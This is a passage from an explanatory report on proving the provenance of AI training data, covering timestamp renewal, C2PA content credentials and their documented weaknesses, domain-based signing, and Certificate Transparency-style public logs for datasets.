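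This trick takes almost no work with a Merkle tree. All 1,024 predictions fit under one root with one timestamp, and the proof for the prediction that comes true is just ten hashes, which don't reveal the other predictions.

A dishonest curator could do the same with a clean and a poisoned version of a dataset. A developer who expected a lawsuit over copyrighted books could stamp two lists of training data, one with the books and one without. Exposing this requires a transparency log, where developers enter their data under their own names and others can spot a second version.

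### Text from before ChatGPT

As AI-generated text has spread across the web, old timestamps have become useful for finding human writing. A developer might look for text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A trustworthy timestamp from 2021 would be strong evidence that a more recent model did not write the text, because nobody can create such a timestamp later.

Few documents are likely to have a timestamp from when they were collected. If a curator stamps a 2015 crawl today, the timestamp shows only that the crawl exists today. The archive's dates may be accurate, but relying on them means trusting whoever kept the files. A developer can gain some confidence in the dates by comparing copies that separate institutions have held since 2015, because a forger would have had to alter every copy.

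The developer also needs an exact copy of the timestamped data. If the timestamp covers the raw page but only the cleaned text survives, the hashes won't match.

Even an accurate date doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and websites were publishing machine translations and automatically generated spam long before that. An earlier cutoff would exclude more machine-written text, but it would also exclude everything people have written since. A timestamp on a new article can't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

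Researchers could still use a dated collection as a baseline, comparing newer text with it to estimate how the web has changed without determining who wrote each page. But because old dates are valuable, people also have a reason to forge them. Someone who could break an authority's signature could generate an article today and backdate its timestamp to 2021.

### Renewing evidence before an algorithm fails

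Hash functions and signatures become less secure as computers get faster and mathematicians find new attacks. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the example of SHA-1, which was a reasonable hash function in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had found a practical way to make two messages with the same hash. The article predicts that SHA-256 will eventually fail too.

A provenance record that has to last for decades will probably outlive the algorithms that protect it. Advice on signatures has already changed several times, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005, the NSA urged people to move from RSA, the oldest practical public-key method, to newer methods based on elliptic curves. Ten years later, it advised those who hadn't yet moved to wait for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers.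 NIST published the first standards for these post-quantum algorithms in 2024.

Bayer and colleagues worked out how to keep a timestamp useful as evidence after the method behind it fails. Before that happens, the owner has the document and its original timestamp stamped together using a stronger method. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it, so the original date still counts. The same procedure can keep a signature valid after its algorithm is no longer secure.

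Renewing a timestamp requires stamping the document and the old timestamp together. In their first paper, Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing only the timestamp, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this. The old timestamp identifies the document only by its old hash. If someone learns to make a different document with the same old hash, a timestamp renewed alone will fit both documents. Including the document itself ties the new timestamp to the original.

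For the corpus of one billion pages, the work needed for renewal depends on which part is failing. If only the authority's signature is weak, the curator can have the root and the old timestamp stamped again, which takes a few kilobytes of data. If the hash function is weak, the root no longer reliably identifies the pages, so the curator has to hash every page with a new function and build a new tree. At 100 kilobytes per page, that means reading 100 terabytes. Someone must also still have the pages, so a curator who kept only links and hashes cannot renew the record.

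Two sets of AI findings made renewal more pressing in late 2026. The first concerned ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards for replacing older signatures. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA, which involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack would need vastly more computation against the standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it has an advantage only on lattice problems much larger than those the standards use.

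The second set of discoveries remains secret and may matter more for existing timestamps. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The NSA also published guidance for operators of national security systems on which algorithms to look for and replace.

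The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the secret from that list, which includes the 256-bit elliptic curves widely used for signatures but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

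NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them much faster, starting with their most critical systems. Soghoian points out that the statement does not name the affected algorithms and does not seem to address the secret findings.

NIST also plans to bring forward its deadlines for retiring the older algorithms, according to Soghoian. It had set them only in October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Under that timetable, NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

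If Valsorda is right, a timestamp authority that signs with a 256-bit curve is at risk. An attacker who worked out its private key could create timestamps with any date, and nobody could tell them from real ones. Even if the authority switched to a new key, the attacker could keep using the old one to sign old dates. A checker would have to reject every timestamp signed with the old key unless the timestamp's owner had renewed it in time.

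Nobody outside a small group knows how long it will be before these signatures can be forged. Renewing a timestamp in December 2026 shows only that it existed then. Someone who already had a working attack in October could have forged a timestamp dated 2021 and renewed it along with the genuine ones. The renewed evidence therefore depends on the assumption that nobody could forge the signature before the renewal.

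Linked timestamps and blockchain anchors are less exposed, because they rely mainly on hashes for the date. The NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, covers public-key algorithms and not hash functions. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve for the signatures that let people spend coins, so a thief who broke it could steal coins but could not move an old root into an earlier block. The indirect risk is economic, because miners earn bitcoin for the computation that protects the chain. Constantin (2026), in *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA'*, reported on the NSA's warning as bitcoin reached a two-year low. If many miners left, new anchors would have less protection, but the many existing copies of the chain would still support the old ones.

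A curator can prepare for such failures by using methods that are unlikely to fail together. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that each scheme can be replaced quickly. For a dataset, that could mean applying an RSA-signed timestamp, an ML-DSA-signed timestamp and a blockchain anchor to the same root. Each record should also name the algorithms it uses, so that when one weakens, the curator can find every record that needs renewal.

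## Sign the data at its source with content credentials

Content credentials help show who made a file, which a timestamp can't do. The camera, editing program or publisher that makes or changes the file signs them. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

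### Signing one photograph

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with such a camera. Under version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026), the camera goes through these steps:

1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. One gives the camera model and perhaps the location, another holds a thumbnail, and a third holds a hash of the image file.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one.
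3. It signs the claim with its private key.
4. It bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds this in the JPEG file.

The signature covers only the claim, but the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains the hash of the picture. If someone darkens the sky, the picture no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash too, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they update the claim to match, the signature fails. They could sign the new claim with their own key, but the manifest would then carry their certificate instead of the camera's.

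The picture's hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest containing the hash is inside it. The camera therefore reserves space for the manifest, hashes everything else, and fills in the space afterwards. The part it skips is called an exclusion range. In the specification's example, the range is 4,213 bytes long and starts at byte 9,960.

An outside authority can also timestamp the camera's signature, but the camera may have no internet connection in a flooded street. In that case, the newspaper can add the timestamp later in an update manifest, which adds information without changing the picture.

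At the newspaper, an editor crops the photograph. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, records the result of the check, and writes a second manifest. This one lists the crop, refers to the first manifest by its hash, and contains a hash of the cropped picture. Both manifests stay in the file. The program can delete some of the camera's assertions, such as the location, but it must declare the deletion. It can't alter an old assertion, or delete the hash of the picture or the list of edits.

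A reader can check both signatures but only the newer picture hash, because the file no longer contains the uncropped picture. The reader has to trust the editing program's account of what it did, but could roughly compare the two pictures by eye if the first manifest included a thumbnail.

### What a validator checks

A program that checks credentials is called a validator. The specification leaves the order of its main checks open, but a typical run looks like this:

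1. Find the manifest, first in the file and then at any outside location that the file or web server gives.
2. Read the claim and check that its required parts are present.
3. Check the timestamp, if there is one, and the certificate of the authority that issued it.
4. Trace the signer's certificate to an authority that the validator accepts, then check the signature on the claim.
5. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
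6. Recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the claim.
7. Check the manifests of any earlier versions.
8. Hash the picture, leaving out the exclusion range, and compare the result with the hash in the newest manifest.

The timestamp has to come before the certificate because certificates expire. Without a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate is valid today rather than on the date of signing, so the credential stops working when the certificate expires.

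Under the specification, a manifest is "valid" if it is intact, correctly signed and not known to be revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. Validity alone is weak evidence of origin, since anyone can create a key, issue a certificate for it and sign any file. But a genuine product's manifest can also fail to qualify as "trusted". *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 187 clips from BytePlus's video generator, Seedance. Their certificates led back to an authority that Mozilla trusts for email but that was not on C2PA's list.

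### Who can get a certificate

C2PA introduced its official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024. The list names certificate authorities, which issue certificates to cameras and software. According to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, approved products must use a certificate that leads back to this list, and approved validators must consult it. A second list covers timestamp authorities.

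To get a certificate, a company first has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which had a soft launch in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes the programme. The company submits a document explaining how the product creates and stores its keys and how it prevents misuse. C2PA says the company may also have to supply evidence from the device's hardware when it requests the certificate. The certificate records the product's assurance level, and the product joins a public list.

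*How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, describes two levels. Level 1 is more flexible, while Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed security. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) mention four levels. That may be the longer-term plan, since Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes two as the initial rollout.

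Approval may mean less than the process suggests. Trust Over IP's notes explain that applicants would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) criticises the programme for relying largely on such declarations without examining how products work or reading their source code. The criticism is based on an early version of the programme's rules. The team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the NSA, but Neal Krawetz's company, Hacker Factor, makes a rival to C2PA called SEAL.

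The certificate identifies a product and its maker, not the person who used it. In the flood example, the first signature identifies the camera company and the second identifies the maker of the editing software. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an additional statement that lets photographers or newspapers prove their identity and describe their role. Naming people has risks, and the World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own study of potential harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech.

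For AI data, the publisher's name is usually more useful than the software's name. A developer who collects the health agency's dose page wants evidence that the agency published it. Under the specification, a validator should let its user accept additional certificate authorities and may let the user keep a private list of individual certificates. A developer could therefore load the certificates of publishers it has checked, but would then be doing much of a certificate authority's job.

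### Text and web pages

For its first four years, the standard covered text only inside certain document formats. It supported PDFs early on and added word-processor files and e-books in November 2023. Version 2.3, from December 2025, introduced a method for plain text that has no file format to hold a manifest.

The method converts each byte of the manifest into an invisible character called a variation selector. Programs normally use these selectors to choose which form of a visible character to display, such as a colour or black-and-white emoji. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. The manifest can survive copying and pasting, but each selector takes up three or four bytes in the most common text encoding. A 4,213-byte manifest would therefore add 13 to 17 kilobytes, more than the text of many articles.

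In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard about this use of the characters, without recommending a response. The specification treats the method as a last resort, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements it.

Version 2.4, from April 2026, also covers web pages and source code. A software library described in PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts manifests in comment blocks in source code and in script or link tags in HTML web pages.

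A web page's credential usually can't carry over to the text that a model trains on, because the hash covers the page's original bytes and the program that extracts the article normally discards script and link tags. A developer would have to check the credential before extraction and keep its own record linking the extracted text to the signed page.

Pages that change at every visit, such as those with new advertisements and comments, are harder to sign because the site has to sign each version on request. The signing service then has to sign whatever the web server sends, so an intruder on that server could get a false page signed without stealing the key. A publisher could avoid this by signing the finished article once, as a separate file, and leaving the rest of the page unsigned.

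The manifest can also be a separate file, often called a sidecar. The publisher might put a .c2pa file next to the original, or have the web server send the manifest's address along with the page. This works for formats that can't hold a manifest, and for archives whose owners don't want to alter old files. The health agency could sign a ten-year-old text file without changing it, though the signature would date from the day of signing.

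A crawler can easily miss a sidecar, because it has to find the sidecar's address, download the second file and store the two together. A hash mismatch doesn't show whether someone changed the page or the crawler fetched the wrong manifest. A mismatch also occurs if the publisher updates a page but forgets its sidecar, so a legitimate correction can look like tampering.

### Stating whether AI may use the content

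Early versions of the standard included an assertion about training and data mining. It covered four uses: data mining, training a generative model, training any other AI model, and giving the content to a trained model as input. For each use, the signer could choose "allowed", "not allowed" or "constrained", and explain any constraint in words.

C2PA removed this assertion in version 2.0, when it narrowed the standard to statements from hardware and software. The working group behind the identity assertion took over the removed one, so a publisher can still include it in a manifest as an addition to the core standard.

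The signature protects the statement from undetected changes, but it doesn't force anyone to obey the statement. A validator can confirm that the manifest is valid without acting on a ban on training. Under version 2.3, a validator may also ignore features from versions it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. A photographer who signed a "not allowed" statement in 2023 can't assume that a current tool will report it. A developer who wants to respect such statements has to look for both the old form and the new one.

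The statement also doesn't prove that the signer had the right to make it. Someone could copy a photographer's work, remove the original credential and sign the copy with a new one that permits every use.

### Valid credentials on false content

By design, validation under the standard does not determine whether an assertion is true. The simplest way to exploit this is to display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it. The camera did capture that image, so its signature is genuine and its record of the time and equipment may be accurate. The specification has an assertion for a depth map, which could show that the subject was flat, but many cameras can't measure depth.

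A dishonest signer can write false assertions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a manifest can pass validation while containing arbitrary statements, whether they were included at the start or added when someone signed the file again. It also describes an attack that makes a real photograph look synthetic. If a developer uses credentials to filter AI-generated images out of a training set, an attacker could use this method to get real photographs removed.

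Someone can falsify details in a file's exclusion range even if the signer is honest, because the credential doesn't protect that part of the file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left a photograph's location unprotected so that users could remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of these photographs, and an approved validator displayed the false location without a warning. Version 2.3 has a status code for extra unprotected data, which a validator could use to warn its users. The researchers would prefer to protect the whole file and use additional signatures to permit deletions.

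### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera with a firmware update. Nikon said users would be able to prove a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. Within weeks, a photographer named Adam Horshack made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes Horshack's first test, which used the camera's multiple-exposure mode. This mode can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a Z6III that had no credentials enabled. He then moved the memory card to a Z6III that had them enabled and used the picture as the first exposure. The camera with credentials signed the result as its own photograph.

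That picture had come from a Nikon camera, but Horshack next wrote a program that could convert any digital image into Nikon's raw file format, and used it on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed this picture too, and that the signed image passed validation.

The camera applied a genuine signature to a false account of where the image came from. Horshack didn't need to break the cryptography or steal the private key, so stronger algorithms or safer key storage would not have stopped him. To prevent the attack, the camera would have to refuse to sign such combinations or record the outside image as a source.

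Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revocation works only if validators check for it, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted the false images.

Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found the same problem months later. They gave a Nikon-signed AI image to two approved validators. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

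The specification makes online revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because a validator's query to the certificate authority could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that checking must be compulsory and that downloadable lists of all revoked certificates would protect privacy better. C2PA rejects such lists because they can be large and slow to download. These drawbacks matter less for an AI developer checking millions of files, who could download each list once instead of sending millions of queries.

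### What happens to honest photographs

Revoking a certificate affects every file signed with it, including authentic ones. If a photographer's flood picture has no trusted timestamp, a validator that finds the revocation has to reject the picture, because it can't determine whether the camera signed the picture before or after the certificate was revoked.

A trusted timestamp can keep the picture valid by showing that it was signed before the revocation. C2PA cites this as an advantage of its design, since a revocation can apply only to signatures made after a certain date. Whether the picture stays valid then depends on the date the revocation takes effect. In the Nikon case, the flaw was in the camera's software, so people could have made false pictures from the first day of the service. The table shows how a validator that checks revocation would treat pictures signed in September under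 two possible revocation dates.

| Picture signed in September 2025 | Revocation effective from November | Revocation effective from the first day of service |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a trusted timestamp | Accepted | Rejected |
| Honest, without a timestamp | Rejected | Rejected |
| False, with a trusted timestamp | **Accepted** | Rejected |
| False, without a timestamp | Rejected | Rejected |

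Neither date separates the genuine pictures from the fake ones. Timestamps work much better when a key is stolen on a known date, because everything signed before the theft can still be trusted.

Even a correctly dated photograph may fail validation under the current rules. If the camera saved the certificate authority's reply that the certificate was in good standing, that reply and the timestamp are enough. If a validator has to query the authority later, version 2.3 also requires the timestamp to fall within the period that the new reply covers, usually a few days. Read literally, this rule would lead a validator to reject a genuine photograph from September if it queried the authority in December.

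Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can also remove or replace the timestamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest authority only stamps the current time, so a replacement would normally make the picture look newer. If the certificate hasn't expired, an attacker could use this to present a picture of an old flood as this week's news. The new timestamp could also put a genuine picture past the date of a revocation, causing validators to reject it.

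Without a timestamp, an expired certificate has much the same effect as a revoked one. Golaszewski and colleagues report that a picture from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. A developer who plans to keep data for years should therefore check credentials on arrival, save the results and add its own timestamps to the files.

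The researchers conclude that C2PA is not ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. They say version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Krawetz has an interest in a competing system, but anyone with the files and the public validators can repeat the tests in which the tools disagreed or missed a change.

The recent findings on cryptography are also a problem for content credentials, because version 2.3 of the C2PA specification permits RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including those using the P-256 curve that Valsorda suspects is broken, but not ML-DSA or any other post-quantum signature. A camera maker that wanted to switch to post-quantum signatures now would have to wait for C2PA to change its list, or produce credentials that validators must reject.

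### Signing with a domain name

Hacker Factor's alternative, SEAL (Secure Evidence Attribution Label), has no trust list. According to GitHub's *SEAL C*, the signer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. To check a file, a validator looks up the public key in the domain's DNS record and uses it to verify the signature.

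This suits web data in some ways. A crawler already knows which domain a page came from. A developer will probably want to know whether the domain's owner approved the file, and the signature shows this. A small publisher can start without applying to a conformance programme or getting a certificate. If someone steals the key, the publisher can replace the DNS record without waiting for an authority to act.

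But domains change hands, as the split-view poisoning study showed. Whoever buys an expired domain can publish a new key and sign new files in the domain's name. Old files also can't be verified once their key disappears from the directory, unless someone kept a dated copy of the key.

A related proposal, *web domain trust anchor*, would keep C2PA's manifests but have validators look for the signer's certificate at a fixed address on the signer's website. It acknowledges that someone who took over the domain could remove the certificate and make old files fail validation, though they couldn't sign with the real owner's key. Each check would also contact the signer's site, which could reveal who is checking what. IETF's *DomainAuthV1* (2025), a draft design, avoids this by packaging the signed directory records with the signature, so validators can check everything offline.

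C2PA (2025) argues for certificate authorities on the grounds that chains of certificates have worked for decades in web browsers, signed PDFs and the European Union's trust lists. An authority can check an applicant before issuing a certificate, while a DNS record shows only that someone controls the domain. That is an advantage for cameras, because buyers can't inspect the software but can judge it partly by who made it.

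This advantage is smaller for web pages. Many ordinary website certificates also establish only that the applicant controls the domain, so the certificate authority may add little to what SEAL provides for a page from an unfamiliar site. A publisher could also combine the two approaches by using C2PA's format for its manifests and publishing its certificate on its own domain. A developer could then add that certificate to its private list, but would still need a way to find out whether the publisher, or someone posing as it, had shown a different certificate to someone else.

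## Enter the data in an append-only public log

Website owners faced the same problem with certificates. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any site, even a bank's, without the owner knowing. Laurie's 2014 article *Certificate Transparency* put the number of trusted authorities at several hundred. Laurie was one of the Google engineers who worked on a solution, which was to list every certificate in a public log. Proposals for logging data mostly copy this approach.

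### The DigiNotar breach

In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, traces the break-in. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage.

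It had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. Attackers used this certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran, until someone posted it publicly on 28 August. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of people. According to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, Google caught the attack through pinning. With pinning, a browser carries its own list of the right certificates for certain sites, which doesn't scale to the whole web.

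The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. The damage also harmed people who had never been targets. Laurie recounts that revoking DigiNotar's own certificates disabled Dutch government services, and people couldn't buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September.

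That November, in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed publishing every certificate in a log that anyone could audit. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. A log can't stop a hacked authority from issuing an unauthorized certificate, but the owner can find it there and demand that it be revoked.

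### From submission to tree head

The resulting system is called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original protocol, which usually runs like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to a log.
2. The log's server checks that the draft leads back to an authority on the log's accepted list. It then returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
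3. The authority puts the promise in the finished certificate, where a browser can check the signature.
4. The server adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs a tree head, which gives the time, the number of entries and the root.
5. Anyone can download the entries, or ask for an inclusion proof that a particular certificate lies under the root.

The check in step 2 keeps out spam. Laurie argues that a log is useful only if it stays small enough for someone to watch, so there is little point in admitting certificates that browsers would reject anyway.

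The engineers first planned to put a full inclusion proof in each certificate instead of a promise. But a reliable log runs on computers in several places, which have to agree on the order of entries before they can produce a proof. During an outage this could take hours or days, and the certificate authorities refused to wait. A server can sign a promise in under a millisecond once it has safely stored the certificate.

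The drawback of this promise is that a certificate can be in use for a day before it appears in the log, and the browser trusts the operator to add it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) notes that browsers typically never contact the log, apart from an auditing service that Google runs for Chrome.

### Proving that a log only grew

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in today's log, but showing that yesterday's entries are still there takes a consistency proof.

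The toy tree from the section on fingerprints, with pages A to D and root 83, can serve as a log with four entries. As before, we combine two hashes by adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

Adding pages E, F and G, whose hashes are 26, 31 and 58, brings the log to seven entries. Combining E and F gives 78 + 217 = 295, which becomes 95. G has no partner, so its hash moves up a level unchanged. Combining 95 and 58 gives 285 + 406 = 691, which becomes 91. Combining the old root, 83, with 91 gives 249 + 637 = 886, so the new root is 86.

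```
                      root 86
                    /         \
            ABCD 83             EFG 91
            /     \             /    \
        AB 65     CD 84     EF 95    G 58
        /  \      /  \      /  \
     A 12 B 47 C 63 D 85 E 26 F 31
```

Suppose a developer saved the tree head with root 83 last week and today receives one with root 86. The consistency proof is a single hash, 91. Without downloading any entries, the developer combines 83 with 91, gets 86, and knows that the first four entries are the same in both trees.

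If the operator had changed page C's hash from 63 to 64, the top of the first four entries would have been 4 instead of 83, and the new root 49. To hide the change, the operator would have to find a hash that gives 49 when combined with 83, which would be infeasible with SHA-256.

The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the old root is still a node in the new tree. A proof that the log grew from three entries to seven needs four hashes, because the developer has to rebuild the old root as well as the new one. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum for a log of *n* entries as log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. For one billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

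A consistency proof works only for someone who has saved an earlier tree head. An operator could also keep two append-only logs and show each to a different audience, so users have to compare the tree heads they receive with each other.

### Serving the log as static files

The original design became expensive as the web grew. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was issuing more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. The yearly cloud bill for its logs was approaching a million dollars. Most of that paid for databases, each holding 7 to 10 terabytes for a six-month section of the log.

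Under the original protocol, a server looks up or computes the answer to each request for a proof. The answers differ for every certificate, so storing them for reuse saves little work. Users who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded the database. Some logs also took longer than the promised 24 hours to add a certificate, and browsers can stop trusting a log for such a delay.

In 2023, Filippo Valsorda suggested publishing the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, that hold 256 hashes or certificates each. A full tile never changes, so any web server or storage service can keep and serve copies of it. Users fetch the tiles they need and work out the proofs themselves. Checking one page in a log of a billion by the method in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* requires three full tiles and part of a fourth, or about 26 kilobytes. A ready-made proof is only 960 bytes, but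 someone has to run a server that can produce it.

In the new design, the server also no longer promises to add a submission later. It holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree with others, and only then replies. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* describes a year-long trial at Let's Encrypt in which a single server handled all writes to each log. Valsorda estimated that a log of his own cost about $10,000 a year, though McPherrin warned that Let's Encrypt's production logs might cost more.

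MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the savings. MerkleMap, a certificate search service that refuses to support the new format, estimates that databases for the old logs should cost at most $200,000 a year in Amazon's cloud and less than $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If so, some of the saving may come from cheaper machines rather than from static files. But static files are still easier to copy and harder to overload, which matters for a log meant for public download.

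Let's Encrypt has since made the switch, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only static logs as current. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) told other operators in *Discussion* that Google's Chrome team was also ready to stop requiring a promise from at least one older log.

### The same dataset for every user

Carlini and colleagues suggested a log for image datasets in which each entry would hold an image's address, its caption or label, and its hash. The log would reveal when a curator, or an intruder, gives different users different lists.

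A laboratory's download program could reject any list whose entries were missing from the log. A dishonest curator would then have to enter the poisoned list in public, where other people could find two versions of one release. Carlini and colleagues expect that outsiders could also use the log to find wrong captions and expired addresses. They also suggest logging datasets that curators distribute as complete copies, as well as the download programs, since a doctored program could skip the checks.

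This was a brief suggestion at the end of their study, without a detailed design or a test. It also wouldn't expose images that were already poisoned when the curator collected them.

### A general standard for logs

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), a standard from June 2026, supplies much of the missing design. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) generalise Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. Their examples come from software, but they say the design would work for other supply chains.

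Suppose the health agency wants to register its dose page. As the issuer, the agency writes and signs a statement containing the page's address, date and hash. It also labels the statement with a subject, such as the page's address, so that anyone can find later statements about the same page. If the agency corrects the dose, it registers a new statement under that subject and leaves the old one in place.

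The log's server checks the signature and then applies its registration policy, the operator's rules for what to admit. If the statement passes, the server adds it to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there. The server can't issue the receipt before adding the entry, whereas a Certificate Transparency log can issue a signed promise to add an entry later. A developer can check the receipt offline, and the agency can collect receipts from several logs for the same statement.

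The operator chooses the registration policy but must record it, and every change to it, in the log. Auditors can then check whether the operator followed its own rules. For web data, the hard part is writing those rules. A certificate log can reject any certificate that doesn't trace back to a list of known authorities, but no such list exists for the world's publishers. An operator could require proof that the issuer controls the domain, which would keep out impostors but admit all 150 sites of the Pravda network.

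Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", not that it is accurate. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. The standard therefore advises users to reject statements for which they can't find a receipt from a log they trust. It also cautions that entries may not appear in the order issuers signed them.

### What to log, and how long it takes

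The smallest useful entry is one Merkle root for each release of a dataset. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on audio classifiers, describes a design in which the developer hashes each sample's identifier, label and files together, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs the root. The developer can also publish the root in a log. The training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match, so changing even one label would halt the run.

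*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar method to record what happens during training. The public record for each batch has a fixed size, while the private one grows with every event. But outsiders see only the root, so the health agency couldn't find out from the log whether a dataset contains its page, let alone which version.

Alternatively, each publisher could sign and log one root a day, covering all its pages. This would let the agency find any root that someone else had registered in its name. The agency would have to supply a proof with each page, but for a site of 1,000 pages that is only ten hashes. If a page changed twice in a day, the log would cover only the version that was live when the agency built the tree.

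The most detailed option is one entry per page. Anyone could then look up the dose page and see the hash and date of every registered version. The log would also expose the address of every page in it, including pages the publisher never meant people to find.

Suppose our corpus of one billion pages comes from ten million sites. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, which presents software for static certificate logs, reports that existing logs receive roughly 300 certificates a second. The software's test logs accepted up to 1,700 a second in Google's cloud, and a test on local storage reached 10,000. Logging one entry per page would take 6.8 days at 1,700 a second, or 28 hours at 10,000.

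| What goes in the log | Number of entries | At 1,700 a second | At 10,000 a second | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root per dataset release | 1 | Under a second | Under a second | A second version of the same release |
| One root per publisher per day | 10 million a day | 98 minutes | 17 minutes | A root that someone else registered in a publisher's name |
| One entry per page | 1 billion | **6.8 days** | **28 hours** | Each registered version of a page |

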